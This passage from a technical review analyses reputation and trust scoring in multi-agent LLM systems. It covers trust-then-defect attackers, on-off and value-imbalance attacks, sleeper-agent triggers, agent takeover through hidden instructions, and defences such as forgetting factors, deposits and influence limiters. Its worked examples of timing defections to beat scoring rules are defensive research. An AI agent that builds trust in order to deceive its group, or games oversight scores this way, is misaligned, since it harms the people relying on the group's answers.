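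The same vote would be wrong every time if the reliable peer started giving wrong answers. The models did much better because they still judged the new answers to some extent, but every model in the table did worse than it had without any history. Gemini 3 Flash, which had gained the most from the records, also lost the most. In the version where the models wrote a free-form summary instead of naming a peer, its accuracy fell from 96.7 to 46.7 per cent, while GPT-5-mini's fell only from 85.6 to 81.1 per cent.

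An adversary may need only two good answers to win some influence. When the history covered two questions instead of five, the three models that Zhou and colleagues tested still gained 3 to 9 points from it. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a trusted peer may later fail or come under someone else's control. As a partial remedy, they propose having the model work out its own answer first and then consider it alongside the peers' answers. When all four peers were wrong on GPQA, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's score from 35 to 55 per cent, still well below the 72.5 per cent it reached without the history.

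### Model-judged trust against a Beta score

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) compared trust scores that models work out themselves with a Beta score computed in code. Five agents negotiate over a project, such as a network of delivery hubs, and a deal needs four votes. Each agent has its own private priorities and a minimum it will accept. The same agents play twenty games in a row, and between games they keep only a trust score for each of the others. One agent secretly wants the talks to fail from the first game to the last, so this study doesn't include an agent that starts out cooperative and later defects either.

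The agents update these scores in one of three ways. With the Beta method, the model counts each party's good and bad acts, such as keeping a commitment or reversing an earlier endorsement without explanation, and a program turns the counts into a score. With the rubric method, the model rates five fixed aspects of behaviour and does the arithmetic itself. With the free-form method, the model chooses its own criteria.

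Sarker and colleagues measured how often an honest agent scored the saboteur below every other agent. Of the three methods, free-form judgement was the most reliable for Gemini 2.5 Flash, at about 98 per cent, but the least reliable for Grok 4.1 Fast, at 75 to 89 per cent. The reverse was true of the rubric, at about 75 per cent for Gemini and 96 per cent for Grok. The Beta method, which computes the score, stayed between 89 and 96 per cent for both. It was less reliable for some other models, and fell to 74 per cent for Grok with reasoning switched off. The other two methods had even lower minimums, with GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning reaching only 54 per cent using the rubric and 47.5 per cent using free-form judgement. A designer who does not know which method suits a model therefore has some reason to prefer the computed score.

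A weakness of free-form judgement is that agents may disagree about what trust means. Some honest agents had instructions to bargain hard, and others to settle readily. With Grok, the hard bargainers gave the saboteur an average score of 0.56, and the others gave it 0.31. Sarker and colleagues suggest that the hard bargainers often took its constant refusals as a sign of reliability, while the others took them as unwillingness to cooperate. The Beta method, which defines good and bad acts the same way for all agents, kept such differences below 0.07.

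The Beta method has its own weakness, because the models reported far fewer bad acts by the saboteur than good acts by honest agents. Honest agents' scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.80, but the saboteur's stayed between 0.42 and 0.51. After twenty games of obstruction, its score was close to that of an agent with no record.

### Knowing whom to trust and acting on it

Agents that received good scores but no advice on how to use them did not reach significantly more agreements than agents without scores, with either Gemini or Grok. Yet every game had at least seven possible deals that would have satisfied all four honest agents, who could have passed any of them without the saboteur. Sarker and colleagues call the shortfall the trust-agreement gap, which is the difference between the agreement rate a model reaches with its scores and the highest rate it could reach with them under the best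 possible instructions. Nobody can test every instruction, but if an instruction raises the rate, the gap is at least as large as the increase.

The next table shows the clearest case, Grok with Beta scores in games where one honest agent bargained hard and three were more flexible. The advice explained what the scores meant and how to use them when making proposals and voting.

| What the honest agents received | Games that ended in a deal |
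|---|---|
| No scores | 45.5% |
| Beta scores without advice | 35.5% |
| The same scores with advice | 66.0% |
| Beta scores, with advice from the start | 68.5% |
| A score of 0.5 for everyone, with advice | 49.0% |
| Random scores with advice | 55.5% |

Advice raised the agreement rate by 30.5 points with the same scores, so the gap here was at least that large. The last two rows suggest that the advice works much better when the scores contain real information. The result does not generalise well. In games with two hard bargainers, Grok gained only 3.5 points in the same comparison, which could be chance. Gemini showed no clear gain from the advice in either set of games, although it often identified the saboteur more accurately than Grok did. Two other models already reached a deal in more than 94 per cent of games without scores, which left little room for improvement.

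The agents' private reasoning helps explain the failures. In many failed games, an honest agent had proposed a deal that would have satisfied every honest agent, but the saboteur and one hard bargainer rejected it. The hard bargainer usually gave the saboteur the lowest score, yet it almost never mentioned in its reasoning that its own vote would decide the outcome. Some agents treated the saboteur's expected rejection as proof that the deal would fail anyway.

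Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, report a much larger effect of reputation, but on cooperation rather than accuracy. In their system, RepuNet, twenty agents describe each other's conduct in words and with a number from −1 to 1, pass on gossip, and decide whom to deal with again. No formula sets the reputations. In three games where selfish behaviour pays in the short run, cooperation ended at 93, 85 and 98 per cent with RepuNet and at 9, 19 and 17 per cent without it. With gossip but no reputations, it ended between 26 and 46 per cent. None of these games has a correct answer, so the results do not show whether the agents could tell which peer is usually right.

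### Stated trust and actual reliance

A designer might try to find out whom a model relies on by asking it. In *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) compared what models say about their trust in another model with how they act towards it. They tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, each paired with a copy of itself. To build trust, they used a short friendly conversation, a prewritten one, or instructions describing a long and close collaboration.

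The experimenters then measured trust in three ways. The model filled in an 18-question psychological questionnaire about its partner, decided how much money to invest with it, and answered disputed questions after the partner had argued for the opposite view. The partner's arguments were the same whether or not the experimenters had built trust beforehand, so any difference in persuasion came from the relationship.

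Every way of building trust made the models significantly easier to persuade, but their questionnaire answers did not follow the same pattern. DeepSeek's answers barely changed, for example, although friendly conversation made it especially easy to persuade. Across all the variants that Buyl and colleagues tried, the correlations between the three kinds of measure ranged from low to strongly negative. An approach that raised stated trust could therefore leave actual reliance unchanged or even coincide with lower reliance.

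This trust came from friendly talk and invented relationships, so the study does not show how well stated trust matches reliance when it rests on past accuracy. Stated trust did match reliance in the negotiations, where the scores reflected conduct and appeared in the voters' prompts. Among offers that met the voter's own minimum, Sarker and colleagues found that agents accepted those from highly trusted proposers 9 to 40 points more often than those from distrusted ones. For a group without computed weights, a more direct check than a questionnaire is to change which peer gives a particular answer and see whether the model's own answer changes. The friendly conversations also show that an agent may be able to gain influence without answering any questions correctly.

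## Trust-then-defect: earning credit in order to spend it

In nearly all the experiments described so far, the hostile agents gave bad answers from the start. A trust-then-defect attacker gives good answers until its score gives it enough weight to change the group's answer to an important question, then gives a bad one. After this first defection, its operator can end the attack, or have the agent go back to good answers and defect again later.

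The agent has to be competent, because only correct answers build a record. Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert*, studied such attackers mathematically and found that one with no information about the right answers can do no better than guess at random. An operator with a strong model doesn't have this difficulty, because its agent can work out the right answer and submit a different one when it defects.

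### Other reasons why a good agent fails

A wrong answer after a long good record has at least four other possible explanations:

- Honest error: an agent that is right 95 per cent of the time still gets one question in twenty wrong.
- Gradual drift: the agent slowly gets worse, for example because the questions move away from the kind it handles well.
- Takeover: an outsider gains control of an honest agent, perhaps by hiding instructions in a document that it reads.
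- A trained trigger: someone has trained the model to misbehave when a particular pattern appears in its input.

The record can be identical in all five cases until the agent's behaviour changes, so until then every scoring formula gives them the same score. The failures that follow tend to differ. Honest errors continue at roughly the old rate, and drift slowly raises the failure rate. A takeover usually causes an abrupt change that lasts until someone repairs the agent. A model with a trigger fails when the pattern appears, even if nothing is at stake. A strategic agent fails when its weight is high and the question is important. These patterns show only after several failures, and one failure may be enough for the attacker.

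A single failure is weak evidence of an attack. Suppose one agent in a hundred is an attacker that always defects on important questions, and the rest are honest and right 95 per cent of the time. If an agent gets an important question wrong, the chance that it is an attacker rises from 1 per cent to only about 17 per cent. A system that expelled agents after one such failure would expel an honest agent five times out of six. After a second such failure in a row, the chance that the agent is an attacker is about 80 per cent.

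*DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence against models with triggers, which it calls sleeper agents. It describes these agents as gradually accumulating trust, as trust-then-defect attackers do, but in its experiments preset triggers determine when an agent misbehaves, whatever its trust score. An investigator may be able to reproduce a triggered failure by repeating the input, but a strategic agent may answer the repeated question correctly because its answer no longer has consequences.

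### When defecting pays

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analysed the choice between keeping a reputation and using it up. In its models, one party must decide whether to trust another without knowing its motives, and the other can demonstrate reliability only through its conduct. People become credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, so even a dishonest adviser has a reason to behave well until it is advantageous to "cash in" on the reputation.

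A simple calculation shows when that is. Suppose that each round in which the group trusts the agent is worth v to its operator. The operator values a benefit that comes one round later at only δ (delta) times as much, where δ is between 0 and 1, because it is impatient or because the arrangement might end. A defection brings in G instead of v, but afterwards the group never trusts the agent again. The lost rounds would have been worth δv + δ²v + δ³v and so on, which adds up to δv/(1 − δ). Defecting therefore pays if

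G − v > δv / (1 − δ)

If δ is 0.95, the right-hand side is 19v, so an agent gains by defecting when the defection is worth more than 20 ordinary rounds. If δ is 0.99, the defection has to be worth more than 100. These thresholds assume that the group notices every defection. If it notices only half, the expected loss is halved, and the threshold for a δ of 0.95 drops from 20 rounds to 10.5.

The operator has the least to lose from defecting when it does not expect to use the agent's reputation again. In the last round before it retires the agent, any gain makes defecting worthwhile. Almost any gain does so if the operator can easily bring the agent back under a new name.

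A pure saboteur gains nothing from honest rounds except trust it can exploit later, so it should hold back as long as it expects a more damaging opportunity to come. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020) examine a similar incentive in *Starting small to communicate*. In their model, an adviser with known motives tells a decision-maker which of two states the world is in. The decision-maker may secretly be biased towards a different decision from the one the adviser would like. If it ever acts on that bias, the adviser stops giving it useful information, so a biased decision-maker will hide its bias as long as enough is at stake in later rounds.

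If the possible bias is large and the decision-maker starts with a poor reputation, the best arrangement for both sides starts with small stakes and raises them over time. The stakes rise just fast enough to leave a biased decision-maker indifferent between hiding its bias and acting on it. Under the model's payoffs, if the bias is as large as the difference between the two states, each decision must matter four times as much as the one before.

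The decision-maker has the hidden motive here, not the adviser, but a hostile agent in a group faces much the same choice. If the group gives new members small tasks first and larger ones later, the agent has a reason to do the small tasks well. The group avoids early damage, but good results on the small tasks are weak evidence of how the agent will behave on the large ones.

Economic models of advice usually let advisers differ in only one respect, such as honesty. *The Confidence Game* (2026), which studies how people delegate decisions to AI systems, lets them differ in both honesty and ability. This suits language-model agents better, since they can give a wrong answer because they are dishonest or because they lack ability.

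### Why reputations wear out

A reputation can also decay without any plan to attack. To save money, for example, an operator might sometimes run a cheaper model than the one that earned the agent its record. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proved that when others observe a player's conduct only imperfectly, the player cannot forever keep up a reputation for behaviour that would not be in its interest if everyone knew its motives.

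An earlier version of the paper, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), illustrates this with a game between one long-lived player and a series of players who each play once. The long-lived player could be a provider that does either careful or careless work, and the others its clients. When a client relies on the provider, the provider earns 2 from careful work and 3 from careless work. The client benefits from relying on the provider only if the work is careful. The client cannot observe the work, only a result that is more often good when the work was careful. Some providers are careful by nature, and the clients do not know whether this is one of them.

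This uncertainty helps a self-interested provider at first. If it is patient enough, it can expect to average at least nearly 2 per round, which is what it would earn if it could bind itself to careful work. But in the long run the clients almost certainly learn what kind of provider they have. The reasoning is simplest if the provider's conduct depends only on its current reputation:

1. Suppose that clients expected even a self-interested provider to be careful every time. A bad result would then give them no information about which kind of provider they had. The provider's reputation would not suffer, so it would have no reason to be careful.
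2. A self-interested provider must therefore be careless at least some of the time.
3. Careless work leads to bad results more often, so the results keep giving the clients evidence, and their beliefs move towards the truth.

A single lapse barely lowers clients' confidence in a well-regarded provider. Suppose careful work succeeds 90 per cent of the time and careless work 80 per cent, and clients are 99 per cent sure the provider is careful by nature. One bad result lowers their confidence to 98 per cent. But if the provider is careless for 100 rounds and 20 of them turn out badly, their confidence drops to 54 per cent.

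The reputation could last if clients could observe the work directly, because they would stop trusting the provider after its first careless job. Cripps and colleagues also suggest that reputations can have lasting effects if something keeps renewing clients' uncertainty about the provider, such as the possibility that it has changed. For language-model agents, that possibility exists whenever the operator can replace the model behind a name.

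The theorem offers some reassurance about agents that persistently cut corners, as long as the group's feedback distinguishes good work from bad. But it puts no limit on how long the group will take to detect them, and it gives no protection against an agent that needs to defect only once.

### What a good record buys

In an earlier example, eighteen correct answers gave an agent a Beta score of 0.95, which let it outvote three agents scored 0.70 under the log-odds rule. Twelve correct answers would have been enough. An agent with r good results and s bad ones has a weight of log((r + 1)/(s + 1)), which exceeds the three agents' combined weight of 2.54 when (r + 1)/(s + 1) is above 12.7.

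After eighteen good answers, the ratio is 19. The first defection halves it to 9.5, so the attacker can win only one such vote. To win two in a row, it needs 25 good answers beforehand, and to win three it needs 38. If the other agents' scores stay the same, each further win requires about thirteen more good answers, which a strong model can often produce easily.

The system can record a defection only after it has counted the vote. A score based on past results can therefore reduce the damage from the first defection only by limiting the weight that a good record can earn.

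### Long memory, short memory and harsh penalties

After the first defection, the scoring rule determines how quickly the attacker loses influence. The table compares three rules for an agent that gives 50 good answers and then begins to fail. The last column shows how each rule treats an honest agent that is right 90 per cent of the time.

| Scoring rule | Score after one failure | Failures until the score is below 0.5 | Good answers then needed to reach 0.9 | Average long-run score of the honest agent |
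|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta score without forgetting | 0.96 | 51 | 417 | 0.90 |
| Forgetting factor of 0.9 | 0.83 | 7 | 31 | 0.83 |
| No forgetting, each failure counts ten times | 0.82 | 6 | 498 | 0.47 |

A long memory gives the most accurate score for an honest agent whose ability does not change, but it also lets an attacker use past successes to offset the most failures. After 50 good answers, the attacker's score falls to 0.5 only after 50 failures. Its influence shrinks before then, but it still takes 21 failures to bring the score below 0.70.

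With a forgetting factor of 0.9, three failures bring the score below 0.70, and seven bring it below 0.5. One good answer then raises it from 0.48 to 0.52, but an agent with that score has almost no weight in a log-odds vote. Without forgetting, an agent that had just dropped below 0.5 would also need only two good answers to get back above it. The rules differ much more in how long an agent takes to become influential again. Returning to 0.9 takes 31 good answers with forgetting and 417 without it, so forgetting lets an attacker try again much sooner.

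Harsh penalties make an agent's score fall quickly and recover slowly, but they also hurt honest agents. If each failure counts ten times, an honest agent that answers nine in ten questions well gets 9 points in its favour for every 10 against, so its score settles near 0.47. A group using the log-odds rule would then give its vote a slightly negative weight, treating it as mild evidence against the agent's own answer. Any agent that errs on more than one in eleven questions ends up below 0.5.

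The penalty can leave an attacker with a higher reputation than an honest agent. An agent on a strong model that defects on one question in fifty and otherwise makes no mistakes settles at 0.83, while an honest agent that errs on one question in twenty settles at 0.66.

A designer could also combine the tenfold penalty with a forgetting factor of 0.9. One failure then lowers the score of an agent with a long good record from 0.92 to 0.48, and the next correct answer raises it to just above 0.5. The agent needs 37 correct answers in a row to return to 0.9. An honest agent that is right 90 per cent of the time has about a 2 per cent chance of answering 37 questions in a row correctly, so it would rarely have a high score.

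### Alternating good answers and defections

An attacker that wants to keep its influence can spread out its defections, as in a typical on-off attack. Zhang and colleagues also describe an "adaptive" attack, in which several malicious agents build reputations but only some of them give wrong answers during the attack, so the others keep clean records.

A score that counts only successes and failures must allow an attacker the same failure rate as an honest agent. Suppose a group relies on any agent with a score of at least 0.70. Without forgetting, an attacker can stay above this line indefinitely while defecting on almost three questions in ten. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, it can defect on every fifth question and keep its score between 0.71 and 0.78. If each failure instead counts ten times, it can defect on only about one question in 25, but honest agents that err more often than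 that will also drop below the line. The attacker can also save its defections for the questions that matter most.

### A guarantee about total mistakes

A group can try to limit its own total number of mistakes instead of estimating each agent's accuracy. Computer scientists call this problem prediction with expert advice, where an expert is any source of predictions. *On the price of exact truthfulness in incentive-compatible online learning* (2024) describes a common method, in which the system keeps a weight for each expert. In each round, it picks an expert at random with probability proportional to the weights, follows that expert's advice, and adjusts the weights once it knows the outcome.

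The best-known rule for adjusting experts' weights is multiplicative weights. Whenever an expert is wrong, the system multiplies its weight by a fixed number below 1. If this number is 0.5, an expert that has made three more mistakes than another has one eighth of the other's weight.

The method's guarantee holds however the experts behave. It compares the system's total mistakes with those of the expert who made the fewest, and the difference is called regret. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017) describe two versions of the guarantee in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*. If the adjustments are small enough for the number of rounds, a system that uses the weights to pick experts at random makes hardly more mistakes per round than the best expert over a long run. A system that uses the weights without randomness may make up to about twice as many mistakes as the best expert.

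Roughgarden and Schrijvers model experts who report whatever will best improve their own future reputation. A designer may be able to make honest reporting the best strategy for such experts. But an attacker wants reputation only to use it up, so the promise of more weight in the future may not deter it.

The guarantee limits how many mistakes the group makes but not which ones. Suppose a group follows whichever of two agents has the greater weight. One is honest and makes 100 mistakes, spread evenly over 1,000 questions. The other is an attacker that answers the first 900 questions correctly and the last 100 wrongly. When the attacker starts answering wrongly, the honest agent has already made 90 mistakes. The attacker therefore has fewer mistakes and more weight until the very end, and the group follows it almost throughout. The group makes about 100 mistakes, no worse than the honest agent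 alone, so the guarantee holds even though the group gets practically all of the last 100 questions wrong.

The guarantee also assumes that the system learns the right answer after each round. *Prediction with Corrupted Expert Advice* (2020) studies what happens when an adversary can partly distort this feedback, as malicious users might on a recommendation service. A judge model that makes mistakes raises a similar problem for language-model agents, even without an adversary.

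### Experts that want the system to fail

Etesami and colleagues worked out how much harm a malicious expert can do to a system that uses multiplicative weights. Their basic model has one honest expert, who is right with probability μ, and one malicious expert, who knows the right answer and the value of μ. Each expert answers 0 or 1, and the system predicts the weighted average of the two answers. Its loss is the distance between its prediction and the truth, so a completely wrong prediction has a loss of 1. If the system relied on the honest expert alone, its average loss would be 1 − μ.

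If the malicious expert has to fix its whole plan in advance, lying every time is close to the most harmful plan in the long run, but it still does little harm. In the simulations, each mistake divides an expert's weight by about 2.7, so a constant liar's weight soon becomes negligible. If it starts with half the weight, it adds less than one mistake to the total, however long it continues. The attacker that behaves well for 900 questions does not cause many more mistakes overall, but it can choose when they happen.

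Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang (2020), in *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction*, showed that the malicious expert can do more damage if it reacts to what happens in each round. It can use a simple form of on-off attack:

1. It starts at a chosen weight and lies.
2. If the honest expert was right, the malicious expert loses weight. It then tells the truth until the honest expert makes a mistake, which restores the lost weight.
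3. It lies again.

The system's average loss rises to

1 − μ + μ(1 − μ)(ρ − ρ′)

where ρ (rho) is the malicious expert's share of the weight before it loses any, and ρ′ is its share afterwards. If the honest expert is right 90 per cent of the time and both start with equal weights, the average loss rises from 0.10 to about 0.12 at the same rate of adjustment as before. Bayraktar and colleagues also proved that no strategy can push it above 1 − μ² in the long run, which is 0.19 here.

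The extra loss is modest, but the malicious expert causes it while being as accurate as the honest expert, since it lies in only one round out of ten on average. A harsher penalty for mistakes makes the attack more effective. If each mistake cuts an expert's weight to a twentieth of its previous value, the average loss is 0.14. If each mistake cuts the weight by only a tenth, the loss stays close to 0.10. Larger cuts let the malicious expert regain more influence each time the honest expert errs.

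In simulations by Etesami and colleagues, the best adaptive attack did more harm than the best fixed plan, and the gap widened with the number of rounds. They also found that an attacker could compute its best adaptive strategy efficiently. Four honest experts of equal accuracy gave almost the same result as a single honest expert with their combined weight, but the results were less similar when the four differed in accuracy.

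As a remedy, Bayraktar and colleagues propose shrinking the adjustments over time. A mistake on the 100th question multiplies an expert's weight by about 0.79, and one on the 10,000th question by about 0.98. They conclude that the average loss returns to 1 − μ in the long run. Their bound limits the system's extra loss, compared with the honest expert's, to about 38 over 1,000 questions and 118 over 10,000.

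The rule as printed does not achieve this. It gives each mistake the rate that applied when the expert made it, so early mistakes count for more than late ones. The bound holds for a slightly different rule, which applies the current rate to all of an expert's mistakes so far. A trust-then-defect attacker can exploit the difference. If the honest expert is right 90 per cent of the time, a malicious one can tell the truth for 810 questions, then lie for 190 and keep most of the weight until close to the end. The system's expected loss is then roughly 170 under the printed rule, which is above the bound of 138, and just over 100 under the corrected rule.

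Even the corrected rule counts an expert's first mistake as heavily as its latest. So in the example where the attacker defects after 900 questions, the system would still follow it for most of the last 100. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, the attacker's Beta score would drop below the honest agent's average after two wrong answers. But the group would lose the guarantee about its total mistakes, and the attacker could regain its influence much sooner.

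## Credit from easy items spent on costly ones

A plain Beta score falls by the same amount whether an agent gets a ten-dollar question wrong or a ten-thousand-dollar one. An attacker can therefore build trust by answering low-value questions correctly, then use that trust to pass off a wrong answer to a high-value one. Researchers call this weakness value imbalance.

Suppose an agent answers 18 questions correctly, each worth $10 to the client, and then defects on one worth $10,000. Its accuracy is still 94.7 per cent, and its Beta score falls only from 0.95 to 0.905. Measured by value, however, it handled only $180 out of $10,180 correctly, or 1.8 per cent. Nineteen more correct ten-dollar answers, worth $190 in total, bring the score back to 0.95.

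This defection is also worth 1,000 ordinary rounds, whereas in the earlier calculation anything over 20 was enough to make defecting worthwhile. Even if the group never trusted the agent again, its operator would stay honest only if it valued each round at least 99.9 per cent as much as the one before.

### Difficulty and stakes

An agent may build its track record on items that are easier than those it is later trusted with, lower in stakes, or both. Success on easy items is weak evidence of skill on hard ones, and success on low-stakes items is weak evidence of what the agent will do when its operator has a lot to gain.

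Differences in difficulty make track records harder to interpret even without an attacker. Suppose a strong agent is right 99 per cent of the time on easy questions and 80 per cent on hard ones, while a weak agent is right 95 and 30 per cent of the time. A run of 18 correct answers to easy questions is only about twice as likely to come from the strong agent as from the weak one, while three correct answers to hard questions are 19 times as likely.

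Differences in stakes matter even when all the items are equally hard. Checking a $10 invoice may take the same skill as checking a $10,000 one, in which case an agent that has checked many small invoices can also check the large one. But its operator had no reason to cheat on the small ones, so adding more of them to the record doesn't show whether the agent will be honest when there is much more to gain by cheating.

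The stakes need not be financial. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes a reputation for people who rate Community Notes, which users write to add context to social-media posts. It acknowledges that an adversary could gain influence by rating many notes honestly, then use it on a few chosen targets.

### What cheating sellers earned

In *Smart Cheaters Do Prosper*, Kerr and Cohen (2009) tested value imbalance and several other strategies in a simulated online market with 100 buyers, 250 honest sellers, 250 sellers who cheated at random half the time, and 250 who followed the strategy under test. Most products were cheap and a few were expensive. Buyers paid first and found out 14 days later whether the seller had cheated them.

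They attacked five systems. In Tran and Cohen's system, each buyer learns only from its own purchases. The Beta system pools the reports of all buyers. TRAVOS also computes a Beta score, but a buyer with enough experience of a seller stops consulting other buyers. Yu and Singh's system is similar but uses a different theory of probability with an explicit measure of ignorance. Basic Trunits, an earlier design by Kerr and Cohen, requires sellers to put up units of trust for each sale.

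The cheating sellers used these strategies:

- Value imbalance: be honest on small sales and cheat on large ones, while keeping the ratio of honest to dishonest sales above a minimum.
- Reputation lag: sell honestly for 45 days, cheat for 15 days while the bad reports are still on their way, then open new accounts.
- Re-entry: cheat from the start and keep replacing the account.
- Proliferation: offer the same goods through many accounts to crowd out other sellers, without necessarily cheating anyone.

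The table shows the average profit of these sellers as a percentage of an honest seller's, over the last 500 of 1,000 simulated days. The last column is for sellers who used separate accounts to run every strategy except proliferation, all at the same time.

| System | Random cheating | Value imbalance | Reputation lag | Re-entry | Proliferation | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and Cohen | 122 | 146 | 139 | 5,573 | 332 | 6,765 |
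| Beta | 63 | 126 | 59 | 229 | 307 | 288 |
| TRAVOS | 58 | 225 | 74 | 310 | 318 | 613 |
| Yu and Singh | 82 | 200 | 270 | 263 | 492 | 723 |
| Basic Trunits | 0 | 35 | 101 | 292 | 521 | 578 |

Random cheating was less profitable than honesty in four of the five systems, so a designer who tested only random cheating would have thought those four reasonably safe. Value imbalance was more profitable than honesty in every system except Basic Trunits. In the Beta system, sellers who used it made 26 per cent more profit than honest sellers while selling 20 per cent less. Honest sellers kept a quarter of the price as profit, while sellers who shipped nothing kept all of it. These figures imply that cheated sales brought in only about a fifth of the attackers' revenue.

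TRAVOS did much worse than the Beta system against this strategy, although the two compute scores in nearly the same way. Kerr and Cohen suggest that TRAVOS buyers were slow to notice a change because they relied on their own good experience and ignored other buyers' warnings. An agent that judges its peers only by its own dealings with them could also be slow to notice a change.

The combined attack beat every reputation system, even though the sellers did not know which one was in use. Accounts whose strategy failed attracted few buyers, while the others made money. Kerr and Cohen did not tune the strategies, so a more careful attacker might have earned more. They also had all buyers report honestly, which favored the reputation systems. However, two thirds of the sellers were dishonest, a far larger share than in most markets. Each figure also comes from a single run, although Kerr and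 Cohen found little variation between runs.

Salehi-Abari and White (2010) later proved that an agent can indefinitely exploit some trust models, including Yu and Singh's, by cheating in cycles of a suitable length.

### Weighting results by value

The most direct remedy is to weight each result in proportion to what was at stake, as Jøsang and Ismail suggested for the Beta score. If every $10 of value counts as one result, the defection in the opening example counts as 1,000 bad results, which lowers the agent's score from 0.95 to about 0.02. The agent would then need 982 more correct $10 answers to get back to 0.5.

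This prevents a quick recovery, but the score before the defection is still 0.95. Whether weighting can prevent the first loss depends on how much money counts as one result. If the amount is $10,000, 18 ten-dollar answers raise a newcomer's score only from 0.50 to 0.504, so the newcomer has almost no influence. An honest agent would then need $180,000 of good work to reach 0.95.

Weighting also makes the score a less reliable estimate of accuracy, because a few large items dominate it. With the ten-dollar unit, if an honest agent answers 100 low-value questions correctly and then gets a $10,000 question wrong, its score drops to 0.09. A correct answer would have raised it to 0.999. The score counts one outcome as a thousand independent ones, so neither figure is a sensible estimate of how often the agent is right. A designer could instead keep two numbers, one for accuracy and one for the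 value at risk.

The system must also have an accurate value for each item. Otherwise, two accomplices could declare a fake job between them to be worth $10,000, and it would count as much as a thousand real $10 jobs.

### Correcting for difficulty

Designers of school exams have long had to compare students who answered different questions. One common method, the Rasch model, gives each student an ability and each question a difficulty on the same scale, and assumes that

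log(p / (1 − p)) = ability − difficulty

where p is the chance of a correct answer. The left-hand side is the same log-odds expression as in the best voting weight. An agent that is right 95 per cent of the time on questions of difficulty 0 has an ability of 2.94. On questions of difficulty 3, the model predicts that it will be right only about 49 per cent of the time. A group that used the agent's easy-question record to set its weight on these questions would give it 2.94 when it deserves roughly zero.

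The model also shows that easy questions reveal little about an agent's ability. For an agent with an ability of about 2.94, a question it has an even chance of answering correctly provides about five times as much information as one it gets right 95 per cent of the time.

The drawback is that the system has to estimate each question's difficulty, usually from how often other agents fail it. This requires many agents to answer the same question, so it doesn't work for new questions. Colluding agents could also fail easy questions on purpose to make them look hard, so that an accomplice earns more credit for answering them correctly.

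Even perfect difficulty estimates would not stop an attacker with a strong model, because its agent could answer the hard questions too. Adjusting for difficulty helps the group avoid relying on agents that lack the necessary skill, but the group still can't use it to predict whether a skilled agent will be honest when the stakes rise.

### Separate records for each kind of task

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, propose keeping a separate record for each kind of work that an agent does. In their example, a client needs a security audit of a program that controls $10 million. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92 per cent success rate, but only ten security audits, all checked by automated scanners. Another has completed 50 debugging tasks with an 88 per cent success rate and 30 security audits with an 85 per cent success rate, and human experts reviewed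 the audits. A single score would probably favour the first agent. Under the proposal, the client ignores the debugging records and gives expert reviews more weight than automated scans, so it chooses the second.

Dividing a record by kind of task leaves less evidence for each decision. An agent with 100 correct answers has a Beta score of 0.99. If those answers are spread evenly over ten kinds of task, it has ten scores of 0.92. It also starts without a record whenever it takes on a new kind of work. Broader categories give more evidence for each score but again let credit from easy tasks count toward costly ones.

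Keeping separate track records for each kind of work does little to account for differences in stakes. A security audit may protect $500 or $10 million, so an attacker could build its audit record on small contracts and then defect on a large one. Expert review makes that record slower and more expensive to earn, but it doesn't change what the attacker gains by defecting. Chishti and colleagues therefore combine separate records with other safeguards, such as deposits that an agent loses if it performs badly and limits on the data and tools it can use. They have not tested the combination in experiments.

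### Capping what a record can unlock

A system can also bar an agent from handling items too valuable for its record. Basic Trunits does this by requiring a seller to set aside units of trust in proportion to the price. The seller cannot use these units for another sale until the buyer reports back. The seller then gains units if the sale was honest and loses the ones it set aside if it cheated. Value imbalance was so unprofitable against Basic Trunits because small sales did not give sellers enough units to cheat on many large ones.

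In a simple version, an agent starts with an allowance of $10, may accept any job worth no more than its allowance, and adds the value of each job it completes well to that allowance. If it can find only $10 jobs, it must complete 999 of them before it can take a $10,000 job. If it can always find the largest job it is allowed to take, its allowance doubles each time, and it needs only ten jobs. In both cases, the agent must do at least $9,990 of good work before it can cause a $10,000 loss.

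The cap slows down a capable newcomer as much as an attacker, and the delay depends heavily on whether jobs of intermediate size exist. A seller whose sales stay level also keeps gaining units it doesn't need, which Kerr and Cohen call surplus trust, and it can cheat with those units without losing any honest business. An agent that is about to retire can cheat with its whole allowance. If new accounts receive free units, an attacker can use them up, open another account and repeat. In the simulation, which gave new accounts free units, this earned almost three times an honest seller's profit.

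Operators face a similar choice when they decide how much money an agent may spend. In *SoK*, a survey of security for agents that make payments, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that loose limits allow large unauthorised transactions, while tight ones obstruct legitimate work. They favour permissions tied to a narrow task over standing access to a whole account.

A deposit from the agent's operator can replace the cap. To deter a defection worth $10,000, the deposit must be at least $10,000 if the client always detects cheating, and at least $20,000 if the client detects it only half the time. A deposit works even if the agent has no track record, but it excludes honest operators who cannot afford it.

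### The influence limiter

A cap on job size works for an agent that does a job alone. In a group that combines answers, the equivalent is a cap on how much one agent can change the result. Resnick and Sami (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, summarise such a method, the influence limiter, which they had introduced a year earlier. They designed it for systems that predict whether a user will like a book or film from other people's ratings, and proved a limit on the damage that fake raters can do. It works as follows:

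1. As each rating arrives, the system updates its prediction for the user and records how far that rating moved it.
2. If the user later rates the item, the system calculates how much each earlier rating reduced or increased the prediction error.
3. It adds the reduction to the rater's running total, or subtracts the increase.
4. On the next item, it restricts the rater's influence so that the worst possible harm is no more than this total plus a small starting allowance.

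Each identity starts with an allowance of c/n, where c is the total damage the designer will accept and n is the largest number of fake identities the designer expects one attacker to control. An identity's harm can exceed the good it has done by at most c/n, so n identities together can do at most c of net harm. This limit holds for any sequence of ratings and any share of honest raters. A rater who wants to maximize their influence does best by rating honestly.

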